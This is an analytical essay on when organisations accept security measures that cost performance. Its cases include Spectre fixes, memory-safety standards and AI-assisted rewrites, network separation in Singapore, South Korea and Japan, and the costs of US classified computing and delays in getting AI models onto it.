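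The committee was less receptive to a bigger change, a proposal called Safe C++ that would have created a rigorously safe subset of the language, similar to the newer language Rust. Slashdot's *C++ Committee Prioritizes 'Profiles' Over Rust-Style Safety Model Proposal* relays co-author Sean Baxter's account that the committee's safety group voted to prioritize "Profiles", which are sets of rules that developers can choose to enforce on their code, and that work on Safe C++ stopped. The vote concerned language design, so it is weak evidence of the trade-offs any one company would accept, but it fits the general preference for protections that leave existing programs unchanged.

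### Meltdown and Spectre

Google had time to deal with a slowdown it had measured in advance, but in 2018 computer owners faced one they had not planned for. Researchers published a class of attacks, including Meltdown and Spectre, on speculative execution, a technique in which a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces that an attacker can use to learn secret data. Some of the fixes restricted speculative execution, which slowed computers that people already owned.

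The size of the slowdown depends on what the computer is doing. In 2025 Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, removed Spectre protections from Intel's Compute Runtime, the software that lets programs use an Intel graphics processor for general calculation. *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier, 2025) reports a 20% gain in speed. The gain applied only to programs that use the graphics processor through two particular interfaces, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in a reader's comment on the post. Games and similar programs would probably gain nothing.

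The penalty was well above the 10% threshold, but the engineers explained that they removed the fixes because they added little security. The operating system's kernel already contained fixes for Spectre, they said, so the additional ones in the graphics software "no longer offer enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff". Ubuntu kept the kernel fixes, and the new software warned users whose modified kernels lacked them. Under the break-even rule, the second set of fixes reduced the risk by so little that even a much smaller penalty might not have been worth accepting.

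Schneier, a security expert, agreed with the decision because these attacks are difficult to carry out and attackers have easier options. Clive Robinson, a commenter on the post, objected that this assumes researchers already know about all the attacks of this type. He noted that more had kept appearing since 2018 and that future ones might be easier to use. Engineers can quickly measure a 20% slowdown, but they can only guess at the value of protection against undiscovered attacks. This uncertainty about the benefit matters more for a new class of attack than for an ordinary bug.

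Another reader said he kept the fixes on the laptop he used for browsing but turned them off on the powerful machines he used for modelling, which had no internet connection. The fixes had slowed those machines by up to 30%. One account isn't enough to establish how common this was, but it suggests that a single threshold for acceptable slowdown may be misleading, because his choice also depended on whether attackers could reach the computer.

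The 2018 fixes also show that software makers will sometimes ship a significant slowdown. One possible explanation is that, after the announcement, customers were likely to find out if a company left them exposed, whereas few customers ask whether a program has a shadow stack. Another is that competing products running on the same processors had the same problem, which limited how much business a company could lose by fixing it. Both explanations fit the models' predictions, and the episode doesn't show which mattered more.

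### The argument for a standard

Customers notice memory errors less readily than they noticed Spectre, so software makers have less reason to prevent them. Watson and colleagues argue that the slow adoption of strong memory safety may be a market failure. Preventing the errors would take engineers away from features that customers ask for, while much of the damage from attacks falls on people other than the software makers, who face little legal liability for it. The shorter magazine version, *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety*, adds that companies can truthfully say they already follow the industry's best practice, because that practice still includes unsafe languages.

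They go further than Akerlof's lemons model, in which only the buyer lacks information about quality, and argue that the seller may lack it too. A software maker may choose a weak protection because it cannot tell how much more a stronger one would achieve. Customers also have no agreed way to ask for strong protection.

They propose a common standard that would define levels of memory safety without prescribing a technology. A buyer could then ask for "strong memory safety", and a supplier could provide it by writing the program in Rust or running C code on CHERI, a processor design that checks memory accesses in hardware. Governments could use the same definitions in purchasing rules, liability laws or subsidies. One sample rule would require all networking equipment shipped after 2034 to have strong memory safety.

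The long notice period is deliberate. A government can reasonably require a technology only when suppliers can provide it widely, but suppliers have little reason to develop it until they expect customers or governments to demand it. A requirement that takes effect many years later gives them that reason without making today's products illegal. Google (2025) supported the proposal, arguing that a common framework would let consumers know how secure each option was.

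Several of the co-authors work for companies that develop memory-safety technology, including Google, Microsoft and Arm, so they have an interest in greater demand for it. Some of their own examples also suggest that a standard is not always necessary, because the companies involved had their own reasons to switch. Over six years, as Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages, memory errors fell from 76% to 24% of the system's reported vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which handles internet traffic for other companies, replaced part of its system with a Rust program and found the new version faster and safer.

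Both cases involve well-funded companies, which Watson and colleagues doubt are typical of the industry, and both involve new programs or new parts of old ones. A standard would matter most where safety is still expensive, and the greatest expense is replacing the billions of lines of existing C and C++.

### Using AI to rewrite old code

Watson and colleagues cite an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. At that price, few companies would replace a working program just to make it safer. They suggest that automated translation could change this.

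It has already done so for at least one large program. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Zig leaves much of the responsibility for memory to the programmer, while Rust's compiler rejects most code that could cause memory errors. By the industry estimate, rewriting Bun's roughly 535,000 lines would cost more than $500 million. One engineer supervising Anthropic's AI model Claude finished the rewrite in 11 days. Old operating-system code may be much harder to translate, particularly where it has few tests to check that the new version behaves like the old one. But Bun's rewrite took so little work compared with the estimate that even a far more difficult project could cost a small fraction of what the estimate predicts.

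Alex Rebert, who works on memory safety at Google, suggested in the 2026 talk *Memory Safety at Scale* that the industry's move to memory-safe software might take until about 2060 at the old pace, but only until about 2035 if AI made software development 10 to 100 times faster. Rebert put a question mark after both dates.

Rewriting is especially useful against temporal errors, which still take a lot of computing time and memory to prevent in old code. Fil-C, a memory-safe version of C, can run existing programs with few changes, but in measurements that Rebert cites, it used up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. Few commercial software makers would ship a slowdown that large. Rust does most of its checking before the program runs, so it usually adds little or no delay for users. Rewriting therefore avoids the slowdown but adds a development cost,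 which AI has sharply reduced.

Some code would remain unsafe even after a mass rewrite. Rust programs usually contain a few "unsafe" sections that people have to review because the compiler cannot fully check them. Rebert also points to software that controls hardware directly, and to browser components that generate machine code while they run. Rewriting such a component in Rust makes the component itself safer, but the code it generates can still be faulty.

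## Cutting staff computers off from the internet in Singapore and South Korea

Commercial software makers seldom ship a protection that slows programs by more than a few percent. Over the same years, Singapore, South Korea and Japan imposed a much blunter protection by cutting ordinary office staff off from the internet. Intelligence agencies have long kept their secrets on separate networks, but these policies covered workers such as tax officials, nurses and bank clerks, who use the internet all day. All three countries changed their policies after seeing the results, so their experience bears on why governments accept a large penalty and why they stop.

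### Singapore's civil service

"Are we happy? I don't think so," Lee Hsien Loong said when he defended the 2016 plan to disconnect Singapore's civil servants from the internet, The Star reported. *Secure Internet Surfing*, a page by GovTech, the government's technology agency, describes the step as a last resort. At the time, no mature product on the market could keep government data safe on a computer that was also online. Officers who needed the web had to use a separate laptop or their own devices.

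The disconnection made small tasks slower. Singaporean civil servants described the effects under false names in *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?*, an article the magazine Rice Media published about a year later. One man at the tourism board walked to another workstation several times a day to download attachments, and his department of 20 shared two connected terminals. Another civil servant could not copy an email address or a spreadsheet formula from the web, so he emailed it to himself or typed it out. Most offices provided tablets or second laptops, but staff still had to move data from one machine to the other.

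A handful of complaints cannot show how much time a typical officer lost, and GovTech admits that separation impeded productivity but gives no figure. If it took ten minutes out of each officer's eight-hour day, the government would lose about 2% of its staff time, or the work of roughly 2,000 people if each of the 100,000 computers had one user. That percentage is smaller than many of the slowdowns that software makers rejected, but an hour of an official's time costs far more than an hour of a processor's.

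One interviewee defended the policy. His department did highly sensitive work and had separated its computers from the internet years before the rest of the civil service, and he thought the inconvenience was preferable to a leak. The break-even rule leads to the same conclusion, since ten lost minutes are easier to justify where a leak would do more damage. But the 2016 plan also covered officials in less sensitive work, such as tourism.

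Some of the workarounds also undid part of the protection. An officer who emails a formula from a connected laptop to an internal account brings material from the internet into the separated network. An officer who looks things up on a personal phone moves some government work to a device that the government's security staff do not control. People will do such things more often when the separation is more inconvenient, so it provides less protection in practice than it was designed to.

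### The hospitals that stayed online

The government left public hospitals and clinics out of the 2016 plan. The health minister, Gan Kim Yong, gave the reasons in the Ministry of Health's *Cyberattack on SingHealth's IT System* (2018). Staff used the internet to read laboratory reports, refer patients to private doctors, hold video consultations and process claims. Integrated Health Information Systems (IHiS), the agency that ran the hospitals' computers, had been studying whether separation was feasible. Hong Kong's Hospital Authority and the American provider Kaiser Permanente had not fully adopted it either. IHiS was also testing a way for staff to browse through quarantined servers, and expected to finish the trial in September 2018.

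Before then, attackers broke into a workstation at SingHealth, one of the country's groups of public hospitals and clinics. They obtained privileged passwords, reached the patient database and copied the personal details of 1.5 million patients, along with records of the medicines dispensed to 160,000 of them, including the prime minister.

Administrators noticed the unusual activity on July 4 and blocked it, and IHiS confirmed on July 10 that it was an attack. Further malicious activity followed, although the attackers took no more patient data. On July 19 Gan ordered SingHealth's computers off the internet, and the other public healthcare groups had followed by July 23. The ministry had put off this penalty while it studied the matter, but accepted it 15 days after the first alarm. A leak of medical records would have been just as harmful in June, but the ministry now thought one more likely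 because it knew that skilled attackers had got in and were still trying.

Teo Chee Hean, the deputy prime minister, said that the government "could, and should, have" separated healthcare computers from the internet earlier, according to CGTN's *Singapore disconnects healthcare computers from the Internet after cyberattack* (2018). He argued that this would have interrupted the attack. That is plausible, but other measures might have interrupted it too. In the Ministry of Health's *Ministerial Statement on the Committee of Inquiry into the Cyber-Attack* (2019), Gan accepted an official inquiry's findings of poorly secured servers, weak passwords and key staff who failed to act in time. Fixing those faults would have interfered much less with patient care.

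The privacy regulator fined IHiS and SingHealth $1 million in total, its largest penalty up to then but less than a dollar per patient. A private hospital company that expected to lose only the fine would have had almost no reason to cut staff computers off from the internet, even though a breach would expose its patients' records permanently. Singapore's government had wider concerns, including public trust.

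Patients were also affected. In the first days, the Ministry of Health's *Temporary Internet Surfacing Separation Implemented At All Public Healthcare Clusters* (2018) warned of longer waits for consultations and test results, and of delays in making insurance and savings claims. Gan said in August that the remaining problems affected efficiency but did not compromise care or safety. But by January 2019 he was saying that separation had caused difficulties in emergency care, in the software that helps doctors choose prescriptions and treatments, and in booking appointments, and that it had disrupted research and teaching.

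Gan's main example was stroke care. Some hospitals had no neurologists, so they used internet video to consult the National Neuroscience Institute about suspected strokes, which need quick diagnosis. Separation interfered with the video software, and the health service had to set up a dedicated line instead. Gan did not say how much longer patients waited or whether any were harmed, so the size of this penalty is as uncertain as the civil service's.

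### Browsing through another computer

In the longer term, Gan planned to vary internet access according to the work staff did. Administrative staff whose routine work did not need the internet would have no access. Most employees would use a separate internet-connected device. A smaller group, mainly clinicians, would get a "virtual browser" on their ordinary computers. A doctor treating a poisoned patient, for example, might urgently need to compare an online database of toxins with the patient's electronic record, which would be hard to do well on two machines.

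A virtual browser, also called a remote browser, runs web pages on a separate computer. When the doctor clicks a link, a server outside the hospital's internal network fetches the page, runs its code, and sends the doctor's computer a picture of the result. The server also passes the doctor's clicks and typing back to the page. Gan compared the server to a decontamination room where somebody opens a letter and sends the recipient only a photograph of it. Any malicious code in the page runs on the server, not on the machine that can open patient records.

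Gan acknowledged that some risk remains. An attacker might break out of the server, and a picture of a fake login page can trick someone into typing a password as easily as the fake page itself. But staff get back nearly everything that separation took away, and they can use it all on one screen.

A six-month pilot was due to begin at the National University Health System in early 2019, with users including pharmacists and emergency doctors. IHiS eventually went well beyond Gan's plan, under which most staff would have stayed on separate devices. OpenGov Asia later reported that more than 75% of the 60,000 public healthcare employees had the browser, and that IHiS expected nearly all to have it by the end of that year. The browser removed most of the inconvenience, though staff computers were still cut off from the internet apart from it and some secure wireless zones.

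The browser did not remove all of the performance penalty. IHiS's successor, Synapxe, has since replaced it with another product. NCS's *Securing healthcare patients’ data & devices* (2024), written by a contractor that did the work, reports that the replacement performs better, which suggests that staff had found the original slow.

The rest of the government took the same approach. GovTech's Secure Internet Surfing service opens web pages in isolated containers, so officers no longer need a second device. A companion tool strips anything that might be malicious from downloads before passing them on. Officers still need approval to visit some sites.

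A substitute like this can lead a government to stop accepting a penalty even if it values security as much as ever. Suppose a breach would cost $1 billion and has a 5% chance of happening each year. Separation lowers the chance to 1%, which is worth $40 million a year, and costs $30 million in lost work, for a net gain of $10 million. Now suppose remote browsing lowers the chance only to 1.5%, which is worth $35 million, but costs $5 million, for a net gain of $30 million. Separation is still slightly safer, but the extra half a percentage point reduction in risk is worth $5 million a year and would cost $25 million. The government would be right to give up the stricter protection, although accepting the $30 million penalty made sense before remote browsing was available.

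### South Korea's banks

Singapore's government imposed separation on its own workforce, while South Korea required private financial companies to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. South Korean regulators introduced the rule in 2013 after a cyberattack paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters (Park, 2026, *Fighting AI with AI*).

Obeying the rule became more burdensome even where it stayed the same, because software changed. In 2013 a bank could run most of what it needed on its own servers. By 2024 many software makers were renting out their programs over the internet, and most generative AI services ran in the cloud. In August of that year the regulator, the Financial Services Commission, published *FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024), which described the rule as a source of inefficiency and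 an obstacle to research and to the use of generative AI. The commission proposed to relax the rule in stages, starting with a "sandbox", a supervised scheme that exempts approved companies from a rule.

| Period | Companies allowed to connect | What they could use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to January 2026 | 32, by individual approval | 85 cloud programs | sandbox conditions |
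| From April 20, 2026 | all financial companies | cloud software for office work | no personal identification or credit data; security review every six months |
| From June 2026 | about 10, chosen from 49 large companies | AI and cloud tools for cyber defence | exemption lasts one year |
| Planned for October 2026 | 15, chosen from 75 companies | AI and cloud tools for cyber defence | exemption lasts one year |

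The Financial Services Commission exempted office software from its network separation rule first. It treated the sandbox as a trial and decided that the 85 programs had been stable enough to justify a permanent exemption, according to its *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026). When the exemption took effect, the commission's *Financial Companies Will be Able to Use Cloud-based Software as a Service* (2026) predicted that companies would save money because they would no longer need their own servers for such programs. The commission kept the old rule for the data that customers would most mind losing.

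In May 2026, South Korea's Financial Services Commission met security chiefs to discuss the threat from Mythos, an AI model made by Anthropic. *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026) announced the commission's next step, which let companies with at least 10 trillion won in assets (about $7 billion) and 1,000 staff apply to use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in their own systems. They had to report what they found so that the commission could write guidance for everyone else.

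The case against separation had been about convenience and growth, but now it was also about security. Attackers could use the best AI models to find a bank's weak points, while the rule kept the bank from using the same models to find them first. Separation closed one route to a breach but made others harder to defend, so it was reducing overall risk by less just as its drawbacks were growing.

Officials said that in the first round, AI analysed millions of lines of code within hours and found weaknesses quickly, regardless of the skill of the staff using it (도, *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*, 2026). The regulator was assessing its own programme, and the AI's speed does not show how many serious weaknesses it missed. On September 3 the commission opened a second round to smaller companies and payment firms and raised the possibility of lifting the rule permanently (Financial Services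 Commission, *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies*, 2026).

A run of breaches began at the end of that month. Shinhan Bank disclosed one that affected about 25,000 customers and involved suspected use of AI, and KB Kookmin and Hana reported others (Lee, 2026, *Bank hacking spree raises stakes for upcoming CEO reshuffle*). Park reports that by early November, 37 companies had notified the authorities of 40 incidents, which exposed more than 473,000 records and led to thefts of at least 1 billion won (about $740,000).

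이데일리's *금융위, 신한·하나·우리·카뱅 등 10개사 망분리 완화…AI 활용 허용* (2026) lists Shinhan and Hana among the banks named for the first exemptions. That does not mean the exemptions let the attackers in. *'빗장 풀려다 해킹 폭탄'···금융 망분리 완화 왜 멈춰 섰나* (이, 2026) reports that the breaches hit lending and office-support systems at the edge of the banks' networks, not the core that separation was meant to protect. The commission nevertheless postponed naming the companies for the second round.

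The commission soon became less cautious. On November 5 its chairman, Lee Eok-won, announced a task force to plan how to remove the whole rule, with a draft due by the first quarter of 2027. 손 (2026) reports in *걸어잠갔던 '금융권 망(網)' 전면 풀린다* that the task force will consider protecting data according to its importance and making chief executives answerable for security. It will also consider "zero trust", in which a system checks every user and device, even those already inside the network. 도 (2026) reports in *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* that on December 1 the commission confirmed it would exempt companies with strong security from the rule.

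The same breaches therefore supported opposite conclusions within about five weeks. They showed that a failure could be expensive, which was a reason to keep every defence, but also that attackers could go round this one, which was a reason to spend the effort elsewhere. The commission acted on both points. In mid-November it proposed that large companies have their systems checked for weaknesses twice a year instead of once, and that every company list all its computer equipment so that neglected systems at the edge would get some attention. *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에* (류, 2026) describes the proposal.

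It is unclear whether the banks are ready. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor of information security at Dongguk University, told Park that regulators should keep different degrees of separation for different systems, because every new outside connection gives attackers another opportunity. *망분리 완화 앞둔 금융권…제로트러스트 전환·보안 투자 과제* (이, 2026) reports that a consultant at an industry conference in November advised companies to plan their security investment in stages of three to five years before the rule disappears, but the commission wants its plan within months. South Korea has announced the end of separation before designing much of the replacement, whereas Singapore had a working substitute before it relaxed any restrictions.

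The banks' attitude also tests the models' prediction that firms object less to a penalty when it falls on all their rivals. South Korean financial companies had long wanted relief from the rule even though it bound their domestic competitors too. A common rule stops a bank from losing customers to less careful rivals, but the bank still has to do without the cloud software and AI. The staged exemptions also let some companies use tools that others could not, which gave those left out another reason to ask for the same exemptions.

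### Japan's local governments

Japan also imposed separation after a breach. In 2015, personal data leaked from the Japan Pension Service. The national government was about to start sharing information between public bodies using residents' identification numbers, and wanted every local authority to improve its security quickly. Local authorities therefore split their networks into three: one for the systems that use the identification numbers, one connected to a closed network shared by public bodies, and one connected to the internet. *国・地方ネットワークの将来像及び実現シナリオに関する検討会 報告書* (2024), by an expert group at Japan's Digital Agency (デジタル庁), describes this history.

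Researchers outside the agencies running the policy collected some evidence of its drawbacks. For *Issues of the internet environment in local governments* (2018), Ito and Mizushima surveyed the directors of Japan's public health centres in 2017. Of those who responded, 72% could reach a national institute's distance-training site from their own computers, but only 40% could watch video. Ito and Mizushima concluded that local governments needed to redesign their networks so that officials could respond properly to a health emergency. A single survey cannot separate the effects of the 2015 policy from those of slow or old equipment, but it suggests that the drawbacks went beyond a few lost minutes.

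BSA's *Network Separation Policy by Central and Local Governments in Japan* (2018) was more critical and called the policy globally unique. BSA lobbies for software companies that had cloud services to sell. Its claim of uniqueness was wrong, since South Korea and Singapore had already adopted very similar policies.

The government later relaxed its guidelines to let local authorities put everyday work computers on the internet-connected network, so that staff can use commercial cloud services and work from home. Staff still have to move data across the boundary around the identification-number systems, which the Digital Agency's experts list as a continuing inconvenience. Central government has gone further, and by May 2024 had about 35,000 staff on a shared system that in principle gives each of them a single computer and combines zero trust with traditional defences.

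The experts want local staff to have the same by about 2030, partly because the existing networks will need replacing around then anyway. They also warn against rushing, because zero-trust products are fairly new and a poorly understood one can add risk. Many local authorities also lack the money or skilled staff to convert all their systems quickly. According to the Digital Agency's *National and local networks*, the agency planned trials of the new approach for 2025.

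### What starts the penalty and what ends it

South Korea's rule, Japan's three-way split and the separation of Singapore's hospitals all followed a serious attack. Singapore's civil service is a partial exception, since GovTech attributes the separation there to a general rise in threats. But South Korea's experience in 2026 shows that a breach pushes officials towards whatever they believe would have prevented it, which does not always mean accepting more of the same penalty. South Korean officials turned to separation in 2013, and to AI tools and better care of neglected systems by late 2026.

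These restrictions have been much slower to lift than to impose. Singapore's hospitals disconnected within days, but South Korea's regulator took 11 years to publish a plan for reform, and Japan's local governments may wait 15 years for a single computer per person. One likely reason is that an official who lifts a rule just before a breach will be blamed for it, while nobody is blamed for thousands of small delays. The pause in October 2026 fits this explanation, because the commission held back an exemption for defensive tools after breaches that had not touched the core network. A restriction may therefore last for years more because officials are wary of lifting it than because they still think the protection justifies the lost performance.

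The penalty ended partly because remote browsing offered a less burdensome substitute and partly because AI and cloud software became too valuable to forgo. A government that adopts remote browsing can keep most of its protection, but one that loosens its restrictions to use AI and cloud software may be accepting more risk, unless the replacement safeguards work as well as it hopes. South Korea's regulator argues that its reforms will improve security, but there is not yet enough evidence to judge.

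Nobody knows how many attacks separation prevented in any of these countries. The nearest thing to a comparison is Singapore between May 2017 and July 2018, when the civil service had disconnected but the hospitals had not. The hospitals suffered the country's worst data breach during that period, but that is one event, and the attackers may have chosen them for their medical records. The health service afterwards introduced separation together with database monitoring, stronger login checks and new tools for detecting intruders, so if later attacks failed, any of these measures could have been the reason.

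The evidence is also lopsided. The independent sources, a magazine's interviews and an academic survey, describe the inconvenience, while nearly everything about the benefits comes from ministers, regulators and the agencies that run the systems. Those officials had reason to defend separation while it was in force and to praise the substitute once they had paid for it. Their decisions are better evidence than their statements. They accepted slower offices and hospitals for years, and most looked for an alternative to separation once they saw a less disruptive form of protection or a large enough benefit from being connected.

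## What classified computing costs the governments that use it

Singapore could let doctors browse the web through a second computer because it accepted the small risk that remained. Governments tolerate less risk with military and intelligence secrets, and they give up far more speed, money and convenience to protect them. Most of the public evidence is American, and it comes from budgets, audits and the dates when agencies received new software.

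American officials mark a document confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, secret if they expect serious damage, and top secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. These definitions appear in the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office is part of the National Archives and checks how agencies handle classified information.

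### Separate networks, locked rooms and cleared staff

An agency that handles both secret and top-secret material usually runs a separate network for each, besides its unclassified one. An analyst may need three computers and cannot simply copy a paragraph from one to another.

The most sensitive networks are kept in a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, a room or building built to stop outsiders from seeing, hearing or picking up signals from the work inside. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 1)* (2023) describes steel frames, soundproofing, shielding against radio signals and a door like a bank vault's. Staff leave their phones and bags outside. Each network also needs its own officials. One approves every change, and others manage security, assess the security manager's work, audit the network and adjust its settings. The article's author works in marketing for a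 data-storage company, so he has some interest in stressing the difficulties.

Everyone who works on classified systems needs a security clearance, which the government grants only after investigating the person's background. A company cannot put a new engineer on a classified project until the clearance arrives, however much it is willing to spend. In 2017 the backlog of investigations kept contractors from meeting the terms of classified contracts, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*. Contractors complained that work had stopped and that there were too few cleared people.

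An agency must also authorize a computer system before using it, even for unclassified work. Reichert (2015), in *Special Purpose IT Derailed*, put the average cost at $78,000 per system, followed by $21,000 a year. His example was a check-in kiosk that would cost less than 50 cents a day, or about $1,100 over six years. At the average rates, the first authorization and five yearly renewals would cost $183,000, more than 160 times the price of the kiosk. The average includes much larger systems, and the Defense Department lets officials relax some requirements for stand-alone equipment, so a real kiosk would probably cost less to approve. But authorization is largely a fixed cost, so it adds proportionally more to the cost of small, useful tools.

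Some organizations escape the penalty by breaking the rules. In 2006 the Air Force began merging its local networks into one. The F-22 fighter's flight-test program relied on a network it shared with the manufacturer, Lockheed, and this arrangement did not fit the plan. According to Reichert, the program stayed out of compliance for several years because its managers gave priority to the tests. The people who would have had to work with the penalty were unwilling to accept it, even though the Air Force's leaders were willing to do so for central control.

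### How an update reaches a classified network

An ordinary office computer downloads a security update over the internet and installs it overnight. Suppose the same update has to reach a top-secret network.

1. The software company releases the update. The classified network cannot fetch it, so an administrator has to notice it and download it on an unclassified machine.
2. Specialists inspect the software. Commercial programs rely on libraries by other developers, and nobody may know everything these contain. Secure facilities sometimes place teams at software companies to remove such libraries and write replacements. This can be the most expensive step, and part of it has to happen again whenever the program changes.
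3. An assessor reviews the change and the authorizing official approves it. The work may take hours, but the update can wait much longer for the right people to be free.
4. A data transfer agent, who has special permission to move files between networks, scans the update and carries it into the secure room on a disk.
5. Administrators install it and security officers check the result.

If the building has three classified networks, staff repeat most of this work for each one. At ten hours per network, updating one program every month would take 360 hours a year. When a drive wears out, staff have to shred it in front of two cleared witnesses.

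Delayed updates also create a security risk, because the network keeps running old software with known faults until the new version arrives. Isolating the network makes those faults harder for attackers to reach, but only if staff follow every security procedure. Electronic Design reports that in 2018 a junior operator at the chipmaker TSMC, whose factories had no internet connection, connected a new machine before anyone had scanned it. A worm spread through the isolated network, and TSMC reportedly lost weeks of work and $200 million.

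Sending information out is slow too. Before an agency releases an old record, other agencies with an interest in it have to review it. According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2018 Report to the President*, many offices had no secure way to send these records electronically, so staff sent copies by mail or courier.

### An $18 billion bill that nobody could audit

The last itemized estimate for the whole US government covers fiscal year 2017. Agencies reported spending $18.39 billion on classification, equal to roughly 3% of that year's defence spending, and contractors spent another $1.49 billion.

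| Category, fiscal 2017 | Government spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting and maintaining classified computer systems | $6.59 billion | 36% |
| Security management, oversight and planning | $5.45 billion | 30% |
| Physical security | $2.63 billion | 14% |
| Personnel security, including clearances | $2.14 billion | 12% |
| Training | $0.84 billion | 5% |
| Everything else, including declassification | $0.75 billion | 4% |

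The government's classification costs had almost doubled since 2009, according to FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018). Price (2015) noted in *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)* that the 2014 figure rose partly because the Defense Department adopted a wider definition of its computer security costs, so some of the growth came from a change in counting.

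The total is a poor measure of the performance penalty. It includes spending on guards and safes that protect paper as well as computers. It leaves out the time analysts lose by changing machines, waiting for approvals or working with old software, which may be worth more than the security spending. It also omits some security spending. Staff filling in the CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* form for fiscal 2017 were told to count a resource only if classification took up at least 51% of its time over the year, so a guard who spent two days a week on a secure room would not be counted. The form also excludes counterintelligence, the work of catching spies.

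The Information Security Oversight Office worried that it could not audit the agencies' figures or reconstruct how they had reached them. The following year, it stopped publishing the total. Unredacted's *ISOO’s FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019) notes that the annual report shrank from 69 pages to 12 and lost most of its statistics. The office's director, Mark Bradley, said he wanted more uniform and accurate data first and expected the change to take several years.

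Federal rules still require the office to report cost estimates to the president every year, as CustomsMobile's *Agency annual reporting requirements* shows. The office collects the estimates but considers them too erratic to support firm conclusions. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, $714 million in 2022, $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. The office could not tell whether spending had really changed that much or agencies had changed how they counted it.

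### How long AI models take to arrive

The delay before governments get a new model is a more direct measure of lost capability. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023. In May 2024, Microsoft put a version on a cloud with no internet connection for American intelligence agencies. Fortune (2024) reported that a Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. The project took 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa (McKay, *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies*). Work must have begun before GPT-4 was public, so the lag would have been longer without that early start.

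A model running on a secret network also needs authorization before it can be used for real work. Microsoft (2025) announced that the government had authorized its Azure OpenAI service for secret data in February 2025 and for top-secret data earlier that year. By then GPT-4 was almost two years old, and OpenAI had newer models. A company could also make its models available sooner by using a system that already had approval. In November 2024 Anthropic and the defence contractor Palantir announced that Claude 3 and 3.5 models were available in Palantir's cloud for secret data.

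| Model | Public release | Classified availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | running on a top-secret cloud, May 2024 | 14 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | authorized for secret data, February 2025 | 23 months |
| GPT-4o, if the authorization covered it | May 2024 | authorized for secret data, February 2025 | 9 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | on a secret cloud, November 2024 | 5 months |

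The lag seems to have shrunk between 2023 and early 2025, although this rests on only a few cases, two of which share the same authorization. After that, the lag is harder to measure. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) notes that officials did not say when the models would arrive or which would come first. Some OpenAI and SpaceX tools were already in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), so the date of the agreements does not show when each company's AI became available.

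By September, users of Maven, Palantir's software for military operations, had xAI's Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, told reporters that these users liked ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Without version numbers and dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the lag kept shrinking in 2026.

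Michael also had an interest in defending the Pentagon's decision to move its classified work off Anthropic's models. The move began in early 2026 because Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use the models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. By September it had moved about 90% of the work. By giving up a leading supplier to avoid limits on how it used AI, the Pentagon accepted a penalty for the sake of control rather than secrecy. The size of that penalty depends on how good the replacements are, and Michael's account of users' opinions is weak evidence of their quality.

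Delays are long even for unclassified work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a service that gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026 that ChatGPT would join the service (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June the launch was expected in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026), but ChatGPT went live on August 31, almost seven months after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the wait to months of security testing. The approval covers sensitive information but nothing classified (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

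Measuring the lag in months also leaves out the features that the approved version lacks. GenAI.mil could not run agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), connect to other programs or work inside an email inbox. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer produced as much work as four hours on government systems. If the official was right, the same work took 12 times as long on government systems, a penalty of 1,100%. One anonymous estimate cannot represent three million users, and a person who pays for Claude at home is probably better at using it than most. But the comparison shows how an agency with a recent model can still lose most of its value when such features are missing.

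The Pentagon is insulated from commercial competition, but it does compete with other armed forces. Officials described the GenAI.mil launch as moving "at wartime speed", which suggests that the department feels some pressure from rivals. The benefits of secrecy may shrink if an enemy with looser rules can use better AI sooner.

### What separation stopped and what it missed

The benefits are as hard to observe here as they were in Singapore and South Korea. A breach in November 2026 allows a partial comparison between unclassified and classified systems. Hackers got into an unclassified system used by the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies. *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that classified systems were unaffected. Separation should have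 this result, but the attackers may never have tried to reach the classified systems, and the government has good reason not to disclose a classified breach.

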